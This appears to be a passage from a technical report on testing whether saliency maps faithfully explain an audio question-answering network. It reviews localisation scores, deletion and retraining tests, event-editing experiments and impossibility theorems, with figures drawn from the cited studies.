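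A small shift in time is a more natural test for sound. In MALiMo, moving the recording by 72 frames should move the map by one column. Moving it by 36 frames changes where every sound sits relative to the cells, which shows how much the map depends on the position of the grid. The cleanest way to shift a clip is to move a little background sound from its end to its start, which keeps its length the same. Even then the match won't be exact, because of the coordinate channels and the second controller's blocks of eight columns. A shift of eight columns keeps those blocks aligned.

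A single map comes from a single set of weights, but "the model learned to attend" sounds like a claim about a design and its training data. Retraining with a new random seed tests that broader claim. If five networks have the same accuracy but their maps highlight different segments, the claim applies to at most one of them. Some variation is harmless, since training can settle on different scales for the feature maps. Comparing gradient times activation as well helps to rule out these differences in scale as the cause.

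Maps also vary with the settings of the method. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, note that researchers often choose these settings arbitrarily or by trial and error, and argue that high sensitivity to them makes explanations harder to reproduce and to trust. A researcher can test this by repeating a SmoothGrad map with half and double the noise, or an integrated gradients map with silence and with average-level noise as the baseline.

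Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. A gradient norm and gradient times activation measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Disagreement is more worrying between two versions of integrated gradients with equally defensible baselines, because they are meant to measure much the same thing. Agreement can also be misleading, because some methods share a component. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation both multiply by the activations, so both may highlight a loud passage only because the activations are large there.

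### What a shortcut could still pass

If a map passes all of these checks, its bright regions depend on what the network learned and on the question, show more than loudness, and would appear again under slightly different conditions. The map is then worth interpreting, though the interpretation could still be wrong.

A network could learn a shortcut for the fire-truck question. It would check the first half of the clip for a fire truck when the question contains "before" and the second half when the question contains "after", without ever locating the alarm. This shortcut would beat guessing because sounds that come before an alarm are more often in the first half.

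This network's map would change if the network's weights were randomised or if "after" replaced "before". It would also differ from the loudness map and stay much the same under a little noise. In a clip with the alarm near the middle and a passing car just before it, the map could even be brightest over the car, where a person would check.

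## Comparing the map with the known times of events

Most readers judge by eye whether a saliency map is bright in the right place. If a dataset records when each event starts and ends, researchers can replace that judgement with a score computed over hundreds of clips instead of one. A model using the half-clip shortcut would often score above chance too, so a good score doesn't establish reasoning about order. But the score can test a simpler claim behind the 2019 figure, that the maps usually fall on the events of interest.

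### Scoring one map

Event annotations give times but not frequencies, so the first step is to add up the map over its frequency rows. This leaves one value per column of cells. Suppose an 80-second clip contains eight events of 10 seconds each, the sixth event is an alarm, and the question is "what did you hear just before the alarm?" The map divides among the events like this:

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (alarm) | 7 | 8 |
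|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map | 4% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 5% |

The simplest score is the share of the map on the target, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call relevance mass accuracy. If the target is event 5, the share is 30%. That event fills 10 of the 80 seconds, so a uniform map would put 12.5% on it. The density ratio, as Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define it, divides one by the other:

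density ratio = share of the map on the target / share of the clip that the target occupies = 30 / 12.5 = 2.4

A uniform map would get a ratio of 1. The highest possible ratio is 8 for this target but only 2 for a target that fills half the clip, so an average ratio over targets of very different sizes is hard to interpret without the shares.

The area under the curve (AUC) over events is the chance that a randomly chosen target event is brighter per second than a randomly chosen other event. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the time that is both bright and in the target, divided by the time that is bright, in the target, or both. It needs a threshold to determine which parts of the clip count as bright.

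| Measure | Target: event 5 | Target: event 5 and the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map | 30% | 40% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.5% | 25% |
| Density ratio | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| AUC over events | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Overlap, brightest 10 seconds | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Overlap, brightest 20 seconds | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The same map can score as perfect or mediocre depending on the measure and the target. The perfect AUC also does not reflect that the sound just after the alarm has 25% of the map's saliency, almost as much as the sound before it. For a question about "before", these two shares are worth reporting alongside the AUC.

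Rescaling the map also changes the share. Squaring every value raises event 5's share from 30% to 47%, and subtracting the smallest value, as plotting software often does, raises it to 38%. Neither changes the AUC. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining colour channels into one value per pixel, and squared norms gave the best shares. Anyone reporting a share therefore needs to state whether they squared the gradients.

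The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) computes several of these measures for time series, such as areas under the curve and the share of a map that falls on its target.

### Choosing the target

For a "before" question, the target should include both the anchor event and its neighbour, because a network has to find the alarm before it can tell which sound came just before it. Other questions need other targets:

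| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| What did you hear just before the alarm? | The alarm and the sound before it |
| How many times did a dog bark? | Every bark |
| Was the first sound louder than the car horn? | Both sounds |
| What was the loudest sound? | The loudest sound, or every sound, since finding the loudest means comparing them all |
| Was there a dog barking? (Answer: no) | None |
| What did you hear before the alarm? (Answer: nothing) | The alarm at most, since it has no neighbour to mark |

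The fire-truck question from 2019 is hard to score because the evidence for its answer, "no", could be the segment just before the alarm or, if there was no fire truck anywhere, the whole clip. Such questions are best left out of the main score or reported separately.

The question "How many sounds were there after the first?" has the opposite problem. Its target is six of the clip's seven events, so if all seven events were equally long, even a perfect map would have a density ratio of only about 1.17.

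Arras and colleagues faced the same choices with questions about CLEVR-style images. They left out existence questions with the answer "no" because no object matches them. For complex questions they defined several targets. The narrowest contains only the objects that the question singles out, such as the grey cube in "how many objects are left of the grey cube?". The widest that still depends on the question also includes every object found at any step of working out the answer. With the plain gradient, 45% of the map fell on the narrowest target and 56% on this wider one. The ranking of the explanation methods changed little between targets, but shares from two papers can be compared only if the papers use comparable targets.

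Target size matters even more. On simple questions about one object, 49% of the plain gradient's map fell on that object. The share was 82% when Arras and colleagues kept only objects covering at least 1,000 pixels.

Researchers should fix the target for every question template before looking at any maps, because in a clip of eight events, one will usually lie near the bright patch, and it is easy to think of a reason why it was relevant. They should also draw the clips at random and use only one question per clip, because maps of the same clip are not independent. If the density ratio is above 1 in 70% of 200 clips, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

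DAQA suits this comparison because its annotations cover every event and its validation set alone has 10,000 clips, although Fayek and Johnson show maps for only one clip. Adding up durations without allowing for the half-second overlaps between events could misplace the last of twelve events by as much as 5.5 seconds. The dataset's generation code is public, so a researcher can record exact start times when building new clips.

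### The 2018 focus-map study

The gradient-norm map had been scored on images a year before the audio figure. Qiu, Xianzang and Zhang (2018) pointed out in *Benchmark Visual Question Answer Models by using Focus Map* that Johnson and colleagues had published such maps without measuring how well they matched the right objects.

Qiu and colleagues generated 250 CLEVR images and four kinds of questions: whether an object exists or how many there are, each with or without a spatial relation such as "behind". Each image had two questions of each kind, for a total of 500 per kind. The program that drew the images also supplied which pixels belonged to each object and which objects matched each question. They averaged the map over each object and calculated the AUC for separating the matching objects from the others.

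The maps often peaked at the edge of an object or just outside it, so Qiu and colleagues blurred the objects' outlines to give nearby pixels some weight. Their printed formula for the blurred score leaves out the map and contains only these weights, which add up to 1 for every object. This must be a misprint, because otherwise all objects would get the same score and every AUC would be exactly 0.5.

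The comparison covered three networks. CNN+LSTM joins a summary of the question to the image features and passes both to a classifier. The other two are versions of the modular network from 2017. One learned from 18,000 examples how to turn questions into programs, and the other learned from 700,000.

| Network | Exist | Count | Exist, with a relation | Count, with a relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
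| CNN+LSTM | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.483 | 0.511 |
| Modular, 18,000 programs | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Modular, 700,000 programs | 0.887 | 0.744 | 0.850 | 0.746 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the modular networks learned where to focus and CNN+LSTM did not. The gap between them is large and appears for all four kinds of questions, which is much better evidence than a few chosen pictures, so the modular networks' maps clearly favour the relevant objects.

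The conclusion about CNN+LSTM is weaker. An AUC of 0.5 means its maps didn't separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones, but a map that highlighted all objects equally would get the same score. The network made some use of the images, since Johnson and colleagues found that it answered 68.2% of existence questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for a network that saw only the question. The architecture may also explain part of the low score. The question joins the image features only at the classifier, and if that classifier were linear, the map would be identical for every question.

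If the map score measured how well a network reasons, the more accurate of the two modular networks should also have the better maps. The accuracies here come from Johnson and colleagues:

| | Accuracy, 18,000 programs | Accuracy, 700,000 programs | Map AUC, 18,000 programs | Map AUC, 700,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 95.3% | 97.1% | 0.814 | 0.887 |
| Count | 90.1% | 92.7% | 0.817 | 0.744 |

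This holds for existence questions, but for counting the more accurate network has the worse maps. Qiu and colleagues noted that the map score dropped and that the maps of the 700,000-program network looked blurrier, and suggested a fault in that network's pretraining. The network's higher accuracy makes that unlikely. Another possibility is that a network can count well while being sensitive to many objects, since counting the green spheres also means ruling out every other object.

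The comparison is not exact. The accuracies cover all of CLEVR's counting questions, many of them more complicated than Qiu and colleagues' templates, and the map scores are reported without margins of error. The paper also doesn't explain how questions that no object matched were scored. Still, the result is a good reason not to use localisation scores and accuracy as substitutes for each other.

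### Benchmarks with sound

Researchers have since scored explanations of audio networks against event times, though mostly for networks that detect sounds rather than answer questions about their order. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) divided recordings into 100-millisecond segments and used AUC to measure how well each explanation separated segments inside the target event from those outside. Their explanation methods mask parts of the recording instead of using gradients, but the scoring works for any map over time. They scored explanations only for correct predictions, because a network that gets the answer wrong may have used something other than the event.

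For a network that detects the word "little" in speech, every method had an average AUC close to 1. Scores were lower for a network that counts kick-drum hits, even though it was right 97% of the time. This was partly because a drum hit starts loud and then fades, so the annotated interval includes near-silence that the network does not need. When only the first quarter of a second of each hit counted as the target, the best method's AUC was also close to 1. DAQA's longer events could cause the same problem, because a network may recognise a passing fire engine from a small part of the sound.

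*Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (Dumpis and Virtanen, 2026) compared a classifier's integrated-gradients maps with the true times of sounds in 97 test clips. The classifier was trained on labels that listed which of ten household sounds were present in each 10-second clip, but not when they occurred. The framewise network in the table was trained on the same kind of labels but gives a separate prediction for each moment.

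| Method | Overlap | Peak inside the event |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Framewise network | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Random map | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% |

The map's peak fell inside the right event far more often than expected by chance, so a gradient map can recover the timing of sounds from a network that never learned it explicitly. This makes Fayek and Johnson's claim about their maps more plausible, although detecting a sound is easier than answering a question about order.

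Dumpis and Virtanen also describe the overlap as close to the framewise network's, but that depends on the threshold. Integrated gradients did best when the threshold marked the top 44% of moments as bright. In the paper's analysis of different thresholds, the framewise network reached 0.54 at its own best threshold, while integrated gradients never exceeded 0.39. At the commonly used threshold of the top 20%, integrated gradients fell to 0.34. The AUC does not require choosing a threshold.

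The loudness baseline scored oddly low, below even a random map. The clips contain at most three events, all well above the background noise, so the loudest moment should fall in the right event about a third of the time. The low score suggests that this baseline was easy to beat, and a loudness control for DAQA should be stronger.

### Good localisation is not faithfulness

All these scores compare a map with what people consider relevant, not with what the network used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can have perfect overlap and still be unfaithful. An extreme case would be software that ignores the network and colours in the annotated event. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *What Did the MLLM Hear?* that agreement in time doesn't establish reliance.

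Giving an accurate map a poor score is just as important an error. This happens when a network uses a shortcut, because an accurate map then highlights the shortcut instead of the target event. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another sound. One classifier learned to detect liquids from clips that also contained a woman speaking. Its recall, averaged over liquid clips and all others, was 0.847 when the liquid clips included speech and 0.579 when they did not, so it clearly relied on the speech. When the researchers kept only the most important moments of each clip and had audio language models describe them, "speaking" was among the recurring descriptions. A benchmark that marked only the liquid as the target would penalise a map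 for correctly highlighting the speech.

The same problem occurs in medical images. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a brain-scan dataset in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. Moving more of the map onto the tumour would make the map look better to a doctor, but it would not necessarily show more accurately what the network uses.

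Some questions reduce this ambiguity. Arras and colleagues repeated their test using only questions about an object's colour, because colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores barely changed, which supports their choice of targets. In DAQA, the closest equivalent is "What did you hear just before the alarm?" With 20 event types to choose from, a network that reliably names the right one almost certainly used the sound itself. If its maps still don't highlight that sound, the likely cause is the map or the wide receptive field of its cells. A yes-or-no question, like the one in the 2019 showcase, doesn't allow that inference.

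Scores based on event times can also disagree with scores based on masking sound. In the 2025 benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues, the SHAP method was the worst of those tested on the drum recordings when judged by event times, but the best when judged by how far the network's score fell after masking the segments it ranked highest.

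## Removing sound to see whether the highlighted regions matter

Event times reflect what people consider relevant, so a score based on them can't show that the network used the highlighted sound. To test this more directly, a researcher removes the highlighted sound from the recording, runs the network again and measures how far the answer score falls.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) named the two standard versions of the removal test deletion and insertion, and proposed them as an alternative to scores based on human annotations.

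### Deletion and insertion, step by step

For a question about a recording, a deletion test works like this:

1. Run the network on the intact recording and note the margin between its answer and a fixed rival answer.
2. Divide the recording into regions and rank them by the map's average value in each.
3. Remove the highest-ranked region, run the network again and note the new margin. Then remove the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.
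4. Plot the margin against the share of the recording removed. A good map makes the margin fall early, so the area under the curve is small.
5. Repeat the test with randomly chosen regions.

An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good map gives a large area under the curve. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to a real input, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank. The paper also found that sharper maps did better at deletion and more spread-out maps at insertion, so a map's resolution can affect which test it does well on.

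Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the probability of an answer, but the logit margin is a safer measure. When a network is confident, the margin can halve with hardly any change in the probability.

Sound should be removed from the recording itself, not from the mapped layer. Setting a few late-layer cells to zero tests whether their values matter, but each value can depend on 38 seconds of sound, so this doesn't show whether the sound in the highlighted region matters.

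### Comparing with matched random regions

Removing almost any sound changes the network's output a little. Suppose silencing the 10% of a clip that the map ranks highest lowers the margin by 2.0, and silencing random regions of the same size and loudness lowers it by 1.6 on average. The map's ranking then accounts for only 0.4 of the drop. Without the random comparison, a reader would attribute the full 2.0 to the ranking.

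Whether 0.4 is convincing depends on how much the random results vary. If only 2 of 100 matched regions lower the margin by 2.0 or more, the highlighted region is unusual, but if 30 of them do, it probably isn't. Matching for loudness is important because removing a loud sound changes more of the input. Matching is sometimes impossible, for instance when the map highlights the loudest passage in the clip, and those clips need to be reported separately.

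The random regions should also have the same shape as the highlighted ones. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trained networks on bird photographs with half of each picture missing, without using any information about a network to choose the missing pixels. Accuracy was 71% when those pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. A map that highlights eight continuous seconds should therefore be compared with a random stretch of eight continuous seconds, because a comparison with scattered fragments would make almost any map look good.

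### Retraining after removal

The main difficulty, even with matched controls, is that an altered recording may be unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that the score can fall because important features are gone or because removing them introduces noise, and that the two causes are hard to separate. DAQA's events follow one another without gaps, so MALiMo's training data probably has no clips with a ten-second silence in the middle.

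In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information remained, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

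Remove and Retrain (ROAR) removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better map. Retraining made a difference in a test on artificial data where only 4 of 16 features carried information. Without retraining, removing the 12 useless features first still lowered accuracy quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until useful features were removed.

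On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and often worse. Squaring their values made them slightly better than random. The gradient norm in the 2019 figure ranks cells by a sum of squared gradients, so the squared version is the closer comparison, although Hooker and colleagues worked with pixels rather than a late layer. Averaging the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of each photograph did far better than random.

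Comparing one kind of map with a random ranking under ROAR takes 50 trained networks, given the five removal levels and five training runs per level used in the original experiments. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that none of these networks is the one that produced the map. They add that accuracy may not fall if another feature carries the same information. For example, if a fire engine passes twice and one pass is removed, a retrained network can recognise it from the other.

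The retrained network can also learn from the gaps themselves, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object and the test removes it, but the position of the hole still shows which side the object was on. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

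The same thing would happen with "did the dog bark before the alarm?" If the map correctly highlights the bark, removing it leaves a gap, and a gap before the alarm means "yes". Rong and colleagues found that the leak can be large. For one kind of map, a network trained only on the outlines of the regions removed from small photographs got almost 80% right, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

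### Filling the gap instead

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), is designed to make the removal hard to notice. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it finds all their values together by solving a system of linear equations. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

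The new filling made the results more consistent. A good map should do well whether the test removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a fixed filling colour and retraining, the rankings of eight explanation methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

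ROAD is still in use. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of pixels that act together, uses it because deletion and insertion create artefacts and ROAR takes a lot of computation. But Song and colleagues found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred maps with a standard filter, which can't add information about the network or the picture because it has access to neither. The blurred map scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

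Blurring turns scattered pixels into connected patches, and removing patches destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results, because its maps are already coarse. An enlarged late-layer map is also coarse, so it may beat a pixel-level map on these tests because of its shape alone.

ROAD's filling method is a poor fit for spectrograms. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD as applicable only to images, because the filling depends on how similar neighbouring pixels are. Filling one missing frame from its neighbours might work well enough, but the same equations would fill a ten-second gap with a smooth fade from the sound before it to the sound after it, plus a little hiss, which is unlike any real recording.

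*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) responds to these disagreements by ranking explanation methods across many test settings instead of one. That seems sensible for choosing a method, but to check a claim about one network and one kind of question, I would rather have a single test with realistic edits.

### How far the protocol can change the verdict

A study of breast scans illustrates how much the results depend on what replaces the removed parts. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied deletion and insertion to a transformer that classifies MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed parts of 116 test scans in four ways: replacing them with black patches, with white patches, or with patches at the scan's minimum brightness, and attention masking, which leaves a patch out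 of the transformer's attention calculation.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the methods. Lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers, weighted by gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Minimum brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
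| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method is clearly better than random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are far better than random. The black value was well outside the brightness range of the test scans, so black patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. A researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that none of these maps were faithful.

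Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods also changes. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places depending on what replaces the removed sound and on whether the area is measured under the whole curve or only over the first 30% of removals. But the differences between them are small and their margins of error overlap, so I think the changing distance from random is the more important result.

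The choice of score also mattered. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes instead of using one class, the method's deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below random. The same problem could affect the 2019 figure, which may show the gradient of all 36 answer scores added together. Adding scores is different from averaging maps, but both mix the chosen answer with the rejected ones.

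They also say that the size of the removed patches and the choice between the predicted and the true class can affect a result, but they didn't vary either in their experiments. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, so the ranking of methods may not fully carry over to better networks. The low accuracy doesn't limit the warning about replacements.

### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

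In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on sound. Their network gives a recording of a machine an anomaly score, which measures how far the recording departs from the machine's normal sound. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide, and set one band at a time to zero. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the change in the anomaly score and a map's average value in that band.

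The experiment covered 14 types of machine, with 200 test recordings of each, and compared four kinds of map. Occlusion, the only one that doesn't use gradients, masks small patches of the spectrogram one at a time and records how much the output changes.

| Map | Overall correlation | Lowest for a machine | Highest for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
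| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion agreed with the network's behaviour much better than the other methods did. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly built into the comparison, because occlusion and the test both remove parts of the spectrogram and measure the effect. For maps of the kind in this report, the variation in Grad-CAM's results is more informative. With the same network design and formula, Grad-CAM agreed closely with the test for one toy car but ranked the bands in somewhat the wrong order for a toy train. A good result on one type of sound is therefore weak evidence about another.

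The experiment does not control for loudness. The lowest band usually holds the most energy, and removing it also hurt anomaly detection most in the development set, so a map that only tracked energy might have scored well. Some of the printed p-values are also hard to believe. A correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861, while one of −0.154 for the same machine has a p-value of 0.000. It is also unclear from the description whether the reference scores come from the original network or from networks retrained without the band.

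Buck and colleagues removed only frequencies, and they name the lack of time masking as a limitation. Removing a frequency band leaves the order of events intact as long as each event remains recognisable, which is an advantage for a temporal question. But it tests the wrong axis for a network like MALiMo, because every late-layer cell can depend on all the frequency bands and the published claim is about time.

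### Edits that change the right answer

Removing a sound from a clip can change the correct answer to a question about order, whereas covering part of a cat in a picture leaves the correct label as "cat". Suppose a clip contains a car horn, a door slamming, a dog barking, an alarm and applause, in that order, and the question is "what came just before the alarm?" Removing the bark changes the correct answer from the dog barking to the door slamming.

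| Edit | Order of sounds afterwards | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Horn, door, dog, alarm, applause | Dog |
| Cut out the dog | Horn, door, alarm, applause | Door |
| Mute the dog | Horn, door, silence, alarm, applause | Door, or "nothing" if "just before" means immediately before |
| Put thunder in the dog's place | Horn, door, thunder, alarm, applause | Thunder |
| Cut out the door | Horn, dog, alarm, applause | Dog |
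| Cut out the alarm | Horn, door, dog, applause | None, since the question no longer makes sense |

An ordinary deletion test would only record that the score for "dog" fell after the bark was cut out. The score would fall in a network that tracks the order of events perfectly, but also in one whose processing the edit has disrupted. To tell them apart, a researcher has to work out the right answer again after every edit and compare it with the network's new answer. If the network's answer changes to "door", which is now the right answer, it has behaved correctly. If the answer is still "dog", the network wasn't relying on that bark, and if it changes to "applause", something else has gone wrong.

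The problem is worse for the fire-truck question in the 2019 figure, whose answer is "no". Suppose a car passes just before the alarm, and the network correctly uses that moment to rule out a fire truck. Cutting out the car leaves the right answer at "no" unless a fire truck came just before the car. The margin may not move either, in which case a deletion test would wrongly count the map as unfaithful. Replacing the car with a fire truck is a better test, because it should change the answer to "yes". As a control, the same fire truck can be placed elsewhere in the clip, where it should make no difference.

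Comparing highlighted regions with matched random ones is also difficult because removing a sound can change the correct answer. In a clip of seven events, removing any one of them changes the answer to "how many sounds were there after the first?" from six to five, so removing a highlighted event may have no more effect than removing a random one. For "what was the third sound?", removing either of the first two sounds moves the fourth into third place. A fair comparison uses only edits that affect the correct answer in the same way.

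DAQA makes this manageable. Fayek and Johnson generated its answers with a program from the list of events, so the same rules can supply a new answer after each edit. The researcher can also build the edited clip from the original recordings instead of altering the finished one. Leaving one event out of an eight-event clip produces a normal seven-event DAQA clip, with the usual short overlaps and background noise. This largely removes the problem that ROAR and ROAD try to solve, without retraining.

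A few details still need care:

- *Whole events.* The brightest 10% of a map will often cover half a bark or part of a siren, and the rest is still audible. It is cleaner to rank the events by their average saliency per second and remove them whole.
- *Position.* Leaving out an event shortens the clip and shifts the relative times that MALiMo receives through its coordinate channels. Replacing an event with another of the same length avoids this.
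- *A harmless edit.* DAQA has 20 recordings of each event type, so one dog can replace another of similar length and loudness. The right answer stays the same, and any fall in the margin measures how much the editing itself disturbs the network.

For ordinary recordings, a person has to listen to each edited clip and decide the answer, which limits how many edits are practical. Even in DAQA, removing an event can't show whether its place in the order matters, so experiments that swap events are also needed.

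### What the impossibility theorems cover

A removal test checks particular maps on particular recordings. Some papers prove mathematical results about what attribution methods can establish in general, and their titles can give the impression that these results rule out saliency maps altogether.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider using an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how a network behaves near a given input, such as "a louder alarm raises the score" and "a louder alarm lowers it". Their main theorem applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score for a baseline. When the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution that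 its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

For these methods, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, both in the worst case over all the networks considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

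For example, two networks might each compute a score from a single input x, which has a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first score is x, and the second is 2x up to x = 0.75 and 3 − 2x above that. Both scores rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current input, so integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in both networks, even though a slight increase in x would raise the first score and lower the second.

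The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question and that the possible networks can vary freely there, as ordinary ReLU networks can. It describes the worst case, so integrated gradients may still be useful for some trained networks, and someone who knows more about a network can do better.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradient-norm maps because they aren't complete, meaning their values don't add up to a difference in scores. In the example, the gradients are 1 and −2, which distinguish the two networks, although a norm would lose the sign. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a score that responds to a feature from one that hardly does, provided the changes are small enough. How small depends on the network, and removing ten seconds of sound is not a small change. The guarantee therefore supports the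 claim that the score is sensitive at the bright cells, but not that the network used the sound there.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. They changed single features by up to 10% of each feature's range and tested whether attributions could predict the effect. On simple tabular data, gradients sometimes did much better than guessing. On three image datasets, every method, including the gradient, did about as well as guessing.

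*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a later paper by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), does cover gradients. It defines an explanation as informative if the explanation narrows the possible functions to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. If we know only that the network is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can bend in any way just beyond that point. Many of the paper's negative results also apply to anything calculated from the gradient, such as its norm.

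The gradient becomes informative if the network's slopes are known to be small and to change slowly. Günther and colleagues also suggest giving explanations that hold throughout a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. Comparing maps from noisy copies of a recording is an informal step in that direction, though testing twenty copies can't guarantee anything about the inputs between them. Günther and colleagues' analysis addresses tabular data, and they leave its consequences for images to future work.

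*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Neighbouring cells in a late layer share most of their receptive fields, so I wouldn't read much into which of two adjacent cells is brighter.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. They calculate that for ten pixels and a network whose slopes are limited, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect a small effect with a probability above 90%. Testing whole sounds takes far fewer runs. For a clip with eight events, removing each event in turn takes eight runs, and testing every combination of events, including the intact clip, takes 256. A researcher can therefore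 measure which sounds the answer depends on without a saliency map, and then use the results to check whether the map was right.

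## Making such maps for audio language models

Removing a sound and asking the question again works with any model that accepts a recording. A gradient map depends much more on the model's design, and most models that answer questions about sound are now designed very differently from MALiMo. *Enhancing Temporal Understanding in Audio Question Answering for Large Audio Language Models* (Sridhar, Guo and Visser, 2024) places DAQA before large pretrained transformers and describes the design that followed. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. A projection module converts them into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from these vectors and the question.

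An audio language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. It has no fixed list of 36 answers, and usually no grid of cells feeding a classifier. A researcher can still differentiate a score with respect to a layer, but has to choose a new score and a new layer.

### A row of positions instead of a grid

The encoders still start from a spectrogram. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 128 mel bands and a new frame every 10 milliseconds, and the encoder reduces it to one vector, or position, for every 160 milliseconds of audio. The encoder in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) produces one position for every 80 milliseconds, and the one in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces one for every 40.

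| Model | Spacing in time | Positions in an average DAQA clip |
|---|---|---|
| MALiMo, late layers | 720 ms | 112, each with 8 frequency rows |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 160 ms | 505 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80 ms | 1,010 |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 40 ms | 2,020 |

Designers have a reason to space the positions fairly far apart. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) compared several encoders, and each worked best when the language model received 6.25 to 12.5 positions per second. For one encoder, doubling the rate from 12.5 to 25 lowered the score on MMAU, a general test of audio understanding, from 66.30 to 46.10.

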